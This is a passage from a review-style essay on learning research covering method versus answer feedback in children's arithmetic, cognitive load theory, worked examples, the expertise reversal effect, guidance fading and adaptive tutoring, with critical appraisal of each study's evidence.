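Method feedback clearly improved pupils' choice of method more than answer feedback did, but it did no more to improve their speed or accuracy in carrying out the method they chose. That makes sense, since method feedback was about the choice, not about how to count or subtract.

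Luwel and Verschaffel also credit feedback in general with the large improvement among pupils with low and average IQ scores. The experiment can't really show this, because every pupil got some kind of feedback. The researchers had also made every pupil use subtraction on many grids before the practice session, and some may have started choosing it simply because they now knew about it. These problems don't affect the comparison between the two feedback groups. But that comparison tested the same skill that the method feedback trained, so it is weak evidence of how far the benefit would spread to other tasks.

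Feedback on the method made little difference in the task where the answer already revealed the method, and a large difference in the task where it didn't. This may explain why the results differed, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to prove it, including the age of the pupils and what "right method" means.

### The effort of thinking about a method

Feedback on a method may also be harder to use. Fyfe and colleagues looked into this in a 2014 study of working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. They measured it in 64 children by reading out digits and asking them to repeat the digits backwards. The study had no group without feedback.

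On problems like the ones they had practised, the children averaged 42% whichever feedback they got. The difference appeared on transfer problems, which had an unfamiliar feature such as subtraction. For children with a weaker working memory, the estimated score was 57% after answer feedback and only 27% after method feedback. For children with a stronger working memory, it was 30% after answer feedback and 45% after method feedback, but that difference could easily be chance. (These are estimates for children one standard deviation below and above the average, not the scores of two separate groups.)

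Fyfe and colleagues think that method feedback overloaded the children who had less capacity to spare. To use it, a child has to remember several steps, connect the feedback to them and think of another approach. Children in the method group did report more effort and frustration. But some of that effort may have come from explaining their methods, which the answer group didn't have to do.

Learners have to do more with feedback on their method than with feedback on their answer, and some seven-year-olds apparently couldn't do it. These results don't show that feedback on the method is less informative.

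### Giving some children the knowledge first

The 2012 finding about prior knowledge had a weakness, because children who know more before a study starts may also differ in motivation, confidence or general ability, and any of these could change how they respond to feedback. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson dealt with this by creating the difference in knowledge themselves.

For their first experiment in 2015, the researchers chose 108 children who couldn't solve any equations of this kind on a screening test. They taught a randomly chosen group a correct method, which was to add up one side and then count up from the number on the other side until the totals matched. The rest spent the time on an unrelated task with sums. All the children then worked through 12 problems. After each problem, half of each group heard whether their answer was right, but no one got feedback on their method.

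| How the children's knowledge differed | Procedural score with feedback | Procedural score without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: little knowledge at pretest | 34% | 20% |
| 2012: moderate knowledge at pretest | 49% | 66% |
| 2015: no lesson on a correct method | 50% | 18% |
| 2015: lesson on a correct method | 62% | 81% |

The reversal appeared again, and this time prior ability couldn't explain it. Feedback helped the children who hadn't had the lesson (*d* of about 1.0) and hurt those who had (*d* of about −0.6). Among children who got feedback, the difference between 50% and 62% was small enough to be chance, so feedback had removed most of the lesson's benefit.

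Among the beginners, nine of the 22 children who got no feedback used the same wrong method on all nine problems with sums on both sides, while none of the children who got feedback did. It is fairly clear that hearing "wrong" made them try something else, and some of them found a method that worked.

The same push to try something else may have hurt the children who already had a good method. In both knowledge groups, feedback led children to try more kinds of wrong method. Children who had had the lesson used a correct method on 77% of the practice problems with feedback and 90% without, though this difference was only marginally significant. A small reason for caution is that the taught children in the group without feedback were already ahead on the first problem, before any child had received feedback. That lead could easily have been due to chance, and the main results held up after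 Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson adjusted for it.

Answer feedback could mislead these children by rejecting a good method after an arithmetic slip, but this happened on only 6% of trials. Excluding the 12 children who had experienced it at least twice didn't change the results. So the harm in this experiment doesn't seem to come from mismatches between method and answer, and method feedback probably wouldn't have prevented it.

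### Why "right" and "wrong" might do harm

In the second 2015 experiment, all the children had the lesson on a correct method. One group then practised without feedback. Another was told after each problem whether they were right and what the correct answer was, and a third was told this only after finishing all 12 problems. If feedback does harm by disrupting practice, delaying it until the end should have avoided that harm.

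Children who received feedback scored lower than those who didn't. Average procedural scores were 83% without feedback, 78% with immediate feedback and 71% with feedback at the end. These gaps are modest, but so many children got everything right that Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson compared the odds of a perfect score instead. The odds were 0.31 times as high with immediate feedback as without feedback, and 0.13 times as high with feedback at the end. If half the children without feedback had got perfect scores, about 24% of those with immediate feedback and 12% of those with feedback at the end would have done so. Conceptual scores also fell, from 53% without feedback to about 40% with it, whenever it was given.

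Children who got all their feedback at the end couldn't have changed methods in response to it during practice, so switching methods can't be the whole explanation. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson suggest two others. Feedback on problems a child can already solve may take up attention without adding anything. Or hearing "wrong" may make children who expected to do well worry about themselves instead of the problem, as Kluger and DeNisi's theory predicts.

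The children's ratings supported neither idea. Those who had received the lesson didn't reliably rate the problems as harder with feedback, and they didn't rate themselves lower. But 82% of the children chose the most flattering option on every question about themselves, so those questions could hardly have detected a loss of confidence.

Better evidence for the second idea comes from Fyfe's doctoral dissertation, *Is that correct?*, which contains these two experiments and two more. Feedback also did harm in a classroom version. In the last experiment, a computer gave the feedback instead of an adult, and the feedback helped, even though all the children had first learned a correct method. Perhaps feedback had done harm earlier because the children were wrong in front of an adult.

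That conclusion depends on comparing separate experiments with different children. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that grades education research, also gave the published computer experiment only a qualified pass because its random assignment was flawed, although the groups it compared were similar at the start. *The source and type of feedback influence children's mathematics performance* (Merrick and Fyfe, 2022) directly compared feedback from a person with feedback from a computer, in 102 children aged six to eight who took part over Zoom. Accuracy depended on which one gave the feedback. But in 2024 the same two researchers published a paper on the benefits of live feedback in person, so a computer isn't always the better choice.

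Computers don't seem to make feedback more effective in general, either. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) found an average effect of 0.41 across 116 interventions with digital feedback, the same average that Kluger and DeNisi found in 1996 for feedback of all kinds.

The finding that feedback's effect depends on prior knowledge has held up reasonably well for equations like these. Fyfe and Brown's 2018 meta-analysis, *Feedback Influences Children's Reasoning About Math Equivalence*, pooled the available experiments and found that feedback helped children with little knowledge and harmed those with more. The effects were stronger for solving equations than for understanding them. However, much of this evidence comes from Fyfe's own experiments, so it is less independent than readers might expect of a meta-analysis.

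In other subjects, learners who know more usually just stop benefiting from feedback. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson cite a statistics experiment in which undergraduates with little knowledge learned more with feedback, while those with more knowledge did equally well without it. Studies likewise found that adolescents who already knew correct methods gained about as much without feedback as with it.

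## Worked examples and the expertise reversal effect

A similar reversal appears in studies where students see how to solve a problem before they get feedback on their own attempts. This research began with algebra, at a time when many educators thought students learned to solve problems mainly by solving a lot of them. Sweller and Cooper tested worked examples as an alternative in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985).

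Aditomo (2009), in *Cognitive Load Theory and Mathematics Learning*, describes a typical task from these experiments, rearranging *a* = *ag* + *b* so that *a* stands alone. Subtracting *ag* from both sides gives *a* − *ag* = *b*. Factoring out *a* gives *a*(1 − *g*) = *b*, and dividing by 1 − *g* gives *a* = *b*/(1 − *g*). Some of the ninth-grade students studied solutions like this one alongside practice problems, while the others solved all the problems themselves.

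Studying a solution took much less time than finding one. On later problems of the same type, the students who had studied solutions were also faster and made fewer errors. In the fifth experiment, which controlled for study time, the group that studied solutions took roughly half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors, according to reading notes by Matuschak (2024). Psychologists call this advantage the worked example effect.

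The advantage disappeared when the test problems differed even modestly in structure from the ones the students had studied. The students had apparently learned to solve particular types of equation rather than learning algebra in general.

### Why solving a problem may teach little

John Sweller began to doubt that problem solving was a good way to learn after he gave students a number puzzle. In *Story of a Research Program* (2016), he recalls asking undergraduates to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting a fixed number. If the fixed number is 69, for example, 31 becomes 93, then 24, then 72, then 3. The solution was always to alternate the two moves. Most students solved the puzzles easily, but very few noticed the alternation, even though knowing it would have let them solve every puzzle immediately.

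Sweller thinks the students were using means-ends analysis. They compared the current number with the goal, looked for a move that would reduce the difference, and repeated this until they reached the goal. This requires keeping the current number, the goal, the difference and the possible moves in mind at once. Working memory holds only about five new items, so little capacity is left for noticing what the solutions have in common. *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) develops this into the central argument of cognitive load theory, that searching for a solution can use up the capacity that learning requires.

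According to this theory, students need to learn schemas. A schema is a stored pattern that lets someone recognise a type of problem and recall the moves it usually needs. A student with the right schema recognises *a* = *ag* + *b* as a familiar type of equation, with the unknown on both sides, while a beginner sees five symbols and a choice of operations. In the first of their 1985 experiments, Sweller and Cooper found that more experienced students remembered equations better than ninth-graders did, and were better at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different solutions.

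The theory distinguishes intrinsic load, the effort the material itself demands, from extraneous load, the effort students waste because of how it is taught. A worked example should help beginners by sparing them the search for a solution, which is extraneous load.

If searching for a way to reach a goal gets in the way of learning, removing the goal should help, even without worked examples. Sweller and several colleagues tested this by replacing instructions such as "find angle X" with "find the value of as many angles as possible", so that students had no particular target to work back from. Students learned more from puzzles, geometry and physics problems in this form. This is good evidence for the theory because they still had to solve problems without being shown how.

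When Sweller's group moved from algebra to geometry and physics, studying worked examples was no better than solving problems. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) describes a geometry experiment in which the students who had solved problems were even faster on the test. The group took several years to find a reason. A geometry solution usually has a diagram and separate text, so a student who reads "angle ABC" must remember the sentence while looking for the angle. When the researchers wrote the text into the diagram, the examples worked.

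Aditomo reviewed eleven studies of mathematics learning based on cognitive load theory and found mixed results for worked examples. One study of word problems in primary school found no advantage. Most of the studies lasted a single short session, and most tested students immediately afterwards on problems close to those they had practised. Aditomo concluded that this evidence gave little support to the strong claim, made by Sweller and two colleagues in 2006, that teaching with minimal guidance leads to poorer learning.

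In a physics course, an example had no immediate advantage over ordinary course material either. Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics*, had 86 students work on an electric field problem with a worked example, the same example delivered by a chatbot, or the lecture script. All three groups improved, and their gains did not differ reliably. On a test four weeks later, the students who had used the plain example did much better than those who had used the script, but fewer students took this test and the groups had differed beforehand.

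### How the advantage turned around

If examples help because beginners lack schemas, the benefit should shrink as students acquire them. Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) tested this on apprentices in mechanical trades, who either studied worked examples or solved problems. All the apprentices went through the same intensive training between stages, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same people when they were beginners and again when they knew more.

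The table gives the effect sizes from a later review, Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (2007). The first two rows are the two experiments from the apprentice study, and the others are related experiments by the same group. A positive number means the method with more guidance did better.

| Task and methods compared | Before training (*d*) | After training (*d*) |
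|---|---|---|
| Programs for relay circuits: examples against problems | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Equations for relay circuits: examples against problems | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Equations for relay circuits: examples against exploration | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Finding faults in wiring: diagram with text against diagram alone | 1.89 | −0.88 |

In the first experiment, the large advantage of examples mostly disappeared but did not turn into a disadvantage. In the second, the apprentices already knew something about the task, and studying examples and solving problems worked about equally well at the start. After training, solving problems worked better, even though the problems had also become more complicated, which should have favoured examples according to cognitive load theory.

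So neither experiment alone shows examples going from clearly better to clearly worse. The third row does show a change of direction, but it comes from only 17 trainees. The first two experiments had 24 apprentices each, and if half used each method, the margin of error on each effect is about ±0.8. The pattern across the experiments is more convincing than any single result.

### Why guidance might get in the way

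Kalyuga argues that guidance could harm advanced students, rather than just being useless to them, because they can't easily ignore it. They have to match what they are reading to what they already know, and this takes up working memory. Suppose a student can rearrange *a* = *ag* + *b* almost at a glance, but starts by moving *b* to the left side instead of *ag*. Unlike a beginner, this student has their own method to reconcile with the three-line solution, and has to work out whether its first line contradicts that method or is only another way of reaching the same result.

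Too little guidance therefore makes beginners waste effort searching for solutions, while too much makes advanced students waste effort checking the guidance against what they already know.

The experiments with examples and problems don't establish this, because their results have a simpler explanation. Students who study examples have less time to practise. Atkinson and colleagues describe a widely used model of how people acquire skills, in which examples matter most at first and practice is critical later, when the aim is to become fast and fluent. An apprentice who already understood the circuits may have needed practice more than explanation. In that case the examples did no harm, but solving problems would have been a better use of the time.

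The experiment with wiring diagrams is better evidence for the redundancy account. The two groups' diagrams differed only in whether they had explanations written into them. After training, the apprentices did better without the explanations and rated the plain diagram as easier to learn from. Practice can't explain that, since leaving out the text didn't give anyone extra problems to solve.

Kalyuga also describes some evidence from reading experiments by Alexander Yeung and colleagues, who put the definitions of difficult words either directly above the words or in a glossary at the end. Schoolchildren understood the text better with the definitions above the words, while university students understood it better with the glossary. The researchers also measured how long students spent on the definitions, and the results fitted the idea that those who knew more were spending effort on definitions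 they didn't need.

### How large the reversal is

*A cornerstone of adaptivity* (2025), a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, pooled 176 effects from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article by Learning and the Brain, which runs conferences for teachers, students with low prior knowledge learned more from teaching with more support (*d* = 0.505), while those with high prior knowledge learned more with less support (*d* = −0.428). On the 20-question test imagined earlier, a beginner given the extra support would get about two more answers right, and an advanced student about 1.7 fewer.

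Both effects are moderate, and the second is nearly as large as the first. If guidance merely stopped helping advanced students, the average effect for them would be close to zero.

The reversal was larger among older students and strongest in higher education, though few studies came from primary schools. It was smaller in languages and the humanities, possibly because problems in algebra or circuit design have fairly fixed steps that a student either knows or doesn't, while a student writing about a novel may always benefit from some guidance.

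The averages cover many kinds of support, so they don't measure the effect of worked examples alone. Individual studies also disagree. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples on Primary School Students* cites an experiment on mathematical argumentation in which examples were particularly effective for students with more prior knowledge. Those students may have been better at picking out what mattered in the examples. Constructing an argument also involves more choices than rearranging an equation, so a student who knows the mathematics may still learn from seeing how an argument is constructed.

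### Examples that students have to finish or repair

Students can read through a worked example without thinking much about it. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (Tithi, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds that demand more work, with 155 undergraduates who were learning to construct proofs in a computer-based logic tutor. In guided examples, students filled in missing links between steps with the help of hints. In buggy examples, they had to find and correct mistakes.

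All three groups spent part of their training solving problems from scratch. The rest of the time, the control group clicked through ordinary worked examples, while the other two groups worked on guided or buggy ones. On the final test, which scored a mix of speed, accuracy and efficiency out of 100, those two groups each averaged about 72 and the control group averaged 68.

Tithi and colleagues then divided the students at the median pretest score. The table shows how often they applied the rules of logic correctly on the test.

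| Type of example | Low prior knowledge | High prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.8% | 74.4% |
| Guided | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Buggy | No reliable difference from ordinary | 82.6% |

The researchers conclude that guided examples helped the students who knew less and buggy examples helped those who knew more. The second conclusion fits the idea that advanced students benefit from harder work. But guided examples raised accuracy by 6.9 points among students with less knowledge and by 5.3 points among those with more. Only the first gain was statistically significant, yet the two are close enough that guided examples may have helped both groups about equally. They did not harm the advanced students, so the result is at most a partial expertise reversal.

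The gains are also less certain than they look. Each cell of the table had only about 26 students, and the significance tests seem to treat each of a student's six test problems as a separate observation. Students with guided or buggy examples spent at least 20 minutes longer on training than the control group, so extra practice may explain part of their advantage. The experiment also does not show whether examples are better than problems, since every group had both.

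### Overload or boredom?

Advanced students may also learn less from detailed guidance because they find it tedious. Learning and the Brain describes an explanation based on self-determination theory, which holds that people learn better when they feel competent, independent and connected to others. Support makes a beginner feel more competent, but an expert who has to go over the basics may feel controlled and stop trying.

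A related explanation is that students who get less help have to think harder. In a 1996 experiment by Danielle McNamara and colleagues, readers who knew a lot about a scientific topic did better on inference questions when the text left out some explanations. McNamara's group thought that having to fill the gaps made these readers engage more actively with the text. Kalyuga counts the same result as an expertise reversal and favours an explanation based on cognitive load. But everyone did better with the fuller version on questions that only required reproducing the text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that redundant text overloads expert readers, unless reproducing a text takes so little capacity that the overload makes no difference.

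Rey and Buchwald (2011), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect*, tested whether cognitive load or motivation explains the effect. They taught 104 students a mathematical method that was new to them, and gave some of them enough practice during the experiment to become relative experts. Additional text improved the beginners' scores and lowered the experts' scores. Differences in reported load could explain this pattern, but differences in overall motivation could not.

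That result favours cognitive load theory, but the two explanations were hard to separate. Part of the motivation questionnaire asked students how likely they thought they were to succeed, and their answers partly overlapped with a measure of load. This makes sense, because a student overwhelmed by the material will probably also expect to fail. Kalyuga accepts that overload can reduce motivation and so strengthen the reversal. Boredom could still matter more over a school year than in this experiment, in which students studied the material for only about half an hour.

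### The trouble with measuring load

Researchers usually measure cognitive load by asking students to rate how hard they worked or how difficult the material was. The inexperienced apprentices, for example, reported less mental load after studying examples than after solving problems. But researchers can't tell from a single high rating whether a student was struggling with a badly designed page, which the theory treats as harmful, or thinking hard about the right things, which it treats as useful.

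Advocates of the theory complicated this by adding a third type, germane load, which is extra effort that helps learning, such as explaining each step to oneself. Kalyuga admits that germane load is sometimes hard to separate from intrinsic load, and argues that the same activity can be useful for a beginner and wasteful for an expert.

Because of this, researchers may be tempted to infer the type of load from the result, which would let the theory explain any outcome without predicting it. On this reasoning, examples that improve learning must have reduced extraneous load, and examples that don't must have increased it. Sweller came close to this after the failures in geometry and physics, when he decided that the question was always whether a particular example reduced unnecessary load.

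The best reply is that Sweller's group tested its explanation. If worked examples had failed because their text and diagrams were separate, combining the two should have restored the advantage, and it did in geometry and physics. The experiments that removed the goal from problems also tested the theory, because they could have failed. Neither test depended on knowing exactly how much load a student was under. The theory is therefore more useful for suggesting changes to a lesson than for explaining afterwards why one went badly.

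The theory has more trouble explaining the effects of expertise. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* points out that the original concept of expertise reversal doesn't specify how expertise changes the effects of teaching methods. Whether instruction harms a student is supposed to depend on how much of the information the student already knows, but the theory gives no threshold.

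### Who counts as an expert?

In this research, an "expert" is usually a student who knows more than the others in the study. Kalyuga defines expertise as the ability to do a particular kind of task fluently, often skipping steps, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. The Chartered College of Teaching, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, likewise distinguishes this narrow expertise from professional expertise.

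Many studies divide students into novices and experts at the median score on a pretest, as Tithi's group did. The median depends on who takes part, so the same student could count as an expert in one class and a novice in another. Students just above and just below the median may differ by a single question. The two groups may also differ in more than knowledge, especially when the novices are schoolchildren and the experts are at university, as in one of Yeung's comparisons.

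Some of these objections have good answers. The apprentice experiments followed the same people as they learned. Rey and Buchwald created the difference in knowledge themselves, as Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson did in their experiments on feedback, so age or general ability can't explain a reversal in either kind of study. An arbitrary cutoff is also more likely to hide a reversal than to create a false one, because it puts students with almost the same knowledge into different groups.

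The objection still stands for a teacher deciding when to stop using examples. If the benefit of support falls in a straight line from 0.505 for the average student with low knowledge to −0.428 for the average student with high knowledge, it reaches zero a little over halfway between them. But each study chose its own students and tests, so that point doesn't correspond to any particular score.

The right moment to reduce help also depends on the task. Kalyuga describes a simulation of how gases behave that used small pictures, such as a burner for temperature. When students considered two quantities at a time, the pictures helped those who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When students had to deal with temperature, pressure and volume together, the pictures helped both groups. A student who needs less help on an easy version of a task can still need full help on a harder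 one.

### Examples and feedback on steps

The expertise reversal effect is good evidence that teachers should show beginners full solutions and show more advanced students less. It is much weaker evidence about step feedback because it concerns guidance, though the redundancy account might apply to some kinds of step feedback. If a tutor explains the reason for every correct line, an advanced student has to compare those explanations with what they already know, much as they would with a worked example. A tick beside each line doesn't give the student a second method to reconcile with their own. Yet in the experiments on the equal sign, hearing little more than "right" or "wrong" lowered the scores of children who already had a good method, so that reversal probably has a cause other than redundancy.

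A few studies have compared worked examples with the step-by-step help of a computer tutor. Some critics had suspected that examples only looked good because the students they were compared with solved problems without support. *The worked-example effect: Not an artefact of lousy control conditions* tested this with a Cognitive Tutor, one of the step-checking programs that grew out of Anderson's research. It compared the standard tutor with a version that added worked examples, which gradually left more of the solution to the student. In the first experiment, students with the examples acquired about the same skill and understanding in less time, and the second experiment also found that the examples saved time.

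*Worked examples are more efficient for learning than high-assistance instructional software* (McLaren, van Gog and colleagues, 2015) reports a classroom experiment with four conditions: worked examples, examples containing errors, problems with a tutor's help, and ordinary problems. Students learned equally well in all four, so a tutor's help with the steps produced no more learning than ordinary problems did, at least in that classroom. Students given worked examples needed much less time, however. For beginners, seeing a complete solution first may be a faster way to learn the steps than having a tutor correct them one at a time.

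## Withdrawing guidance as learners improve

If full solutions help beginners but hold back students who know more, a teacher eventually has to stop showing those solutions. Sweller's group usually followed each example with a similar problem, so students went straight from seeing every step to producing every step. Guidance fading makes the change gradual by leaving out one more step in each new example.

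Take the equation 5(*x* − 2) + 4 = 3*x* + 10. A worked example could solve it in four steps:

1. Expand the bracket: 5*x* − 10 + 4 = 3*x* + 10.
2. Combine the numbers on the left: 5*x* − 6 = 3*x* + 10.
3. Collect the *x* terms on one side and the numbers on the other: 2*x* = 16.
4. Divide by 2: *x* = 8.

The student studies this solution and then works through four more equations that differ only in their numbers. The teacher can leave out steps starting with the last, which researchers call backward fading, or starting with the first, which they call forward fading.

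| Equation | Backward fading: the student does | Forward fading: the student does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (full example) | Nothing (full example) |
| 2 | Divide | Expand |
| 3 | Collect, divide | Expand, combine |
| 4 | Combine, collect, divide | Expand, combine, collect |
| 5 | All four steps | All four steps |

With backward fading, the student always continues from correct lines, and the first step they do alone is a simple division. With forward fading, the student has to decide how to begin but can check the attempt against the printed lines below it. Große (2015), in *Fostering modeling competencies*, points out a practical problem with forward fading. A student might begin by subtracting 4 from both sides, which gives 5(*x* − 2) = 3*x* + 6. That is a good start, but the next printed line doesn't follow from it.

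### Fading compared with examples followed by problems

Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000), in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, first tested backward fading in two ninth-grade physics classes in Germany. The pupils calculated what it cost to run various electrical devices. One class of 20 pupils had faded examples, while the other class of 15 had two full examples, each followed by a whole problem. Both classes had to produce half of the steps themselves, so they received the same amount of help and only its distribution differed.

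Two days later, the fading class averaged 79% on problems with the same solution but new stories and numbers, and the other class averaged 62% (a *d* of about 0.65). On problems that needed a different solution, the averages were 36% and 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. The classes had scored almost the same on a pretest, but each method was used in only one class and the teacher was also one of the researchers, so something other than fading could have caused the difference.

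A laboratory experiment with 54 American psychology students removed some of these doubts. The researchers randomly assigned students to the two methods, presented the probability problems on a computer, and used forward fading. Fading again led to better results on similar problems. Students in the fading group also made fewer errors while practising, which statistically accounted for at least part of their advantage.

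A third experiment, in *From Example Study to Problem Solving* (Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues, 2002), compared the two directions and found that backward fading worked better. The benefit for unfamiliar problems remained unreliable, so *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill, 2003) combined fading with prompts that asked students to identify the principle behind each worked step. In two experiments, this combination had medium to large effects on both similar and unfamiliar problems and took no extra time.

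### Students learn the steps they have to do

In *How Fading Worked Solution Steps Works*, Renkl, Atkinson and Große (2004) asked whether the direction of fading matters in itself. They found that the position of the missing steps made little difference. Students learned most about the principles behind the steps the researchers had left out.

This makes comparisons between forward and backward fading hard to interpret, because the direction also determines how often students practise each step. In the four-step example, a student with backward fading divides four times but expands a bracket only once, and forward fading reverses those counts. If students find expanding hard, forward fading may do better simply because it gives them more practice at it.

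That could explain why one study had the opposite result. Moreno, Reisslein and Delgoda (2006), in *Toward a Fundamental Understanding of Worked Example Instruction*, taught 99 engineering freshmen to calculate the total resistance of a parallel circuit in three steps. After one full example and three practice problems, students with forward fading averaged 11.1 out of 12 on similar problems, and students with backward fading averaged 7.6. The first step was to apply Ohm's law to every resistor, and an error there makes the later steps wrong too. Students practiced this step three times with forward fading but only once with backward fading.

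Moreno and colleagues suggest that the material was easy enough for students to benefit from solving steps on their own immediately. Their other results support this. Students who solved every step of all three problems and got feedback after each step averaged 10.2, also well above the backward-fading group.

Große found little benefit from fading in either direction when 143 German eighth-graders learned to turn everyday situations into equations, solve them and interpret the result. Pupils who had full examples followed by problems did best at translating between situations and equations, scoring 2.0 out of 4, compared with 1.6 for forward fading and 1.3 for backward fading. Backward fading beat forward fading on solving a pair of equations. Both groups had practised this middle step equally often, so the amount of practice can't explain the difference, but the result comes from a single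 test question and only just reached significance.

Fading has therefore worked reasonably well on problems like the practised ones, though not always better than alternating examples and problems. No direction of fading is best for every task, so a teacher would probably do better to decide which steps need practice than to follow a rule about direction.

### Schedules that follow the learner

A fixed schedule withdraws guidance on a step at the same point for every student, which is too early for some and too late for others. Adaptive fading withdraws it once the student seems to understand the step.

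Ron Salden and colleagues tested this in a Cognitive Tutor for geometry. *Measuring Learning Progress via Self-Explanations versus Problem Solving* (Otieno, Schwonke and colleagues, 2011) describes the laboratory experiment, in which 57 German students worked on problems about angles. At each step, students had to name the principle that justified the answer. For example, the complement of a 60-degree angle is 30 degrees because complementary angles add up to 90 degrees.

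One group also had to work out all the numbers. The other two groups began with the numbers filled in. The tutor removed them on a fixed schedule for the second group, and for the third when a student's reasons suggested that the student understood the principle.

The adaptive group did better than the other two groups combined, with a *d* of 0.49 immediately afterwards and 0.59 a week later. A classroom experiment largely repeated the pattern. But one of the two combined groups had no worked steps at all, so part of the advantage may come from having examples rather than from having them fade at the right moment. The immediate result was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts differences only in the predicted direction.

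Otieno and colleagues then looked at which mistakes during practice best predicted test scores. On similar problems immediately after practice, the correlation with scores was −0.65 for wrong reasons and −0.34 for wrong numbers (0 means no relationship, and −1 means more mistakes always go with lower scores). On unfamiliar problems a week later, the correlations were −0.49 and −0.12.

A student can get 30 by subtracting the only two numbers shown, so a correct number may be weak evidence of understanding, even when it answers a single step. However, the comparison is somewhat biased against numerical answers, because the tutor had filled in many of them for two of the groups, leaving fewer attempts by which to judge those students.

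### Estimating what a student knows

To adapt to a student, a tutor needs an estimate of what the student knows. Many tutors use knowledge tracing, a method that Corbett and Anderson developed for their programming tutor. The software estimates the probability that the student has learned each rule, and updates that estimate after every attempt.

In *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Tithi, Alam and colleagues (2026) used this method in the logic tutor with the guided and buggy examples from their group's earlier experiment. They assumed that a student who knows a rule still slips 10% of the time, and that a student who doesn't guesses correctly 30% of the time. A correct attempt is three times as likely from a student who knows the rule (90% against 30%), so it triples the odds that the student knows it. A wrong attempt is seven times as likely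 from a student who doesn't know the rule (70% against 10%), so it divides those odds by seven.

If the estimated probability starts at 50%, one correct attempt raises it to 75%, while one error lowers it to 12.5%. The software then adds a little to allow for learning during the attempt. After each problem, the tutor compared these estimates with averages from earlier classes. When the next item was an example, students who were behind got a guided one to complete, and students who were ahead got a buggy one to correct.

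A second group's policy was trained by reinforcement learning on the records of 103 earlier students, with rewards for high test scores and short working times. A control group got a random mixture of examples and problems. On the final test, the control group averaged 65.7 out of 100, the knowledge-tracing group 72.3 and the reinforcement-learning group 72.5.

Tithi and colleagues think the benefit may come mainly from adaptation itself, whatever the method. This is doubtful for reinforcement learning, which chose guided examples 60% of the time and buggy ones only 4%. A fixed schedule with mostly guided examples might have worked as well.

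The knowledge-tracing group is better evidence, because its students got nearly the same mixture as the control group, and the main difference was which students got what and when.

The three groups applied the rules with similar accuracy (72% to 75%), so the higher scores mostly reflect faster work and shorter proofs. A random mixture is also a weak baseline, because a sensible teacher using a fixed schedule would at least start with the easier tasks.

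### When the student doesn't answer

Tutors built on language models have less information to act on, because a student in a chat can ignore the tutor's question. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming tutor that breaks a task into decisions, such as whether to apply a surcharge before or after a discount. The tutor first asks the student to decide. If the student doesn't use that help, the tutor gives a narrower hint, then a contrasting case, and eventually the answer to that one decision. As soon as the student uses the help, the tutor goes back to the lightest form.

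In the experiment, 131 adults each used this adaptive tutor, an unrestricted assistant, and a tutor designed to ask questions and never give the answer, with a different Python task for each. The adaptive tutor required as much thinking from learners as the question-only tutor did, and frustrated them less. It gave away the full answer in one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor.

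Learners often didn't reply to the tutor's question. Hou and colleagues found that reducing help still worked when the learner's message addressed the current decision, even superficially. They compared effort, delegation and frustration, so their results don't establish that people could program better afterwards without the tutor.

Fading can improve performance in practice without improving learning. In *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?* (Pashler and Mozer, 2012), people learned to sort stimuli by a single feature, such as the length of a line. Fading here meant starting with exaggerated differences and making them smaller. When the software adjusted the difficulty to each person, people did much better in training but no better on the final test. In later experiments, where the lines also varied in irrelevant ways, fading did improve final test scores. Perhaps easy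 cases are most useful when learners still have to discover which feature matters.

### Giving feedback less often

Teachers can withdraw feedback as well as worked steps. LearnLab's *Fading*, a reference page from an American research centre on learning, lists the move from immediate to delayed feedback as one form of fading. The student still does the same amount of work but has to wait to find out whether it was right.

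Moreno and colleagues' circuit experiment included a comparison of this kind, although the timing of feedback stayed fixed throughout practice. Some students got feedback after each step, and others got feedback on all three steps at the end of the problem. The first group averaged 10.2 out of 12 on similar problems and the second averaged 9.1, but with about 20 students in each group, this difference is not reliable. This comparison does not test step feedback against answer feedback, because both groups found out which steps were wrong.

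Most research on reducing feedback is about how people learn movements. Someone who practises throwing at a hidden target can feel the throw, but needs another person to report where the ball landed. Psychologists call this report knowledge of results, and it resembles answer feedback. In 1984, Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter set out the guidance hypothesis, which holds that these reports guide learners towards the right movement but can also make them dependent on the reports. A learner who hears the result after every throw may pay less attention to how the throw felt, and may keep making small corrections instead of settling on a stable movement.

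*Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning* (Winstein and Schmidt, 1990) tested how the frequency of feedback affects learning. People learned to move a lever in a set pattern. In the first experiment, those who got feedback on only some of their attempts learned about as well as those who got it on all of them, which counts against the view that more feedback is always better.

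In the next two experiments, Winstein and Schmidt gave one group feedback on an average of half its attempts, often at first and then less and less. On a later test without feedback, this group did better than people who had practised with feedback on every attempt. It also did better when the test included feedback, so its advantage didn't come only from being used to working without it. However, these experiments changed both the amount of feedback and its timing, and the first experiment suggests that reducing the amount alone may not be enough.

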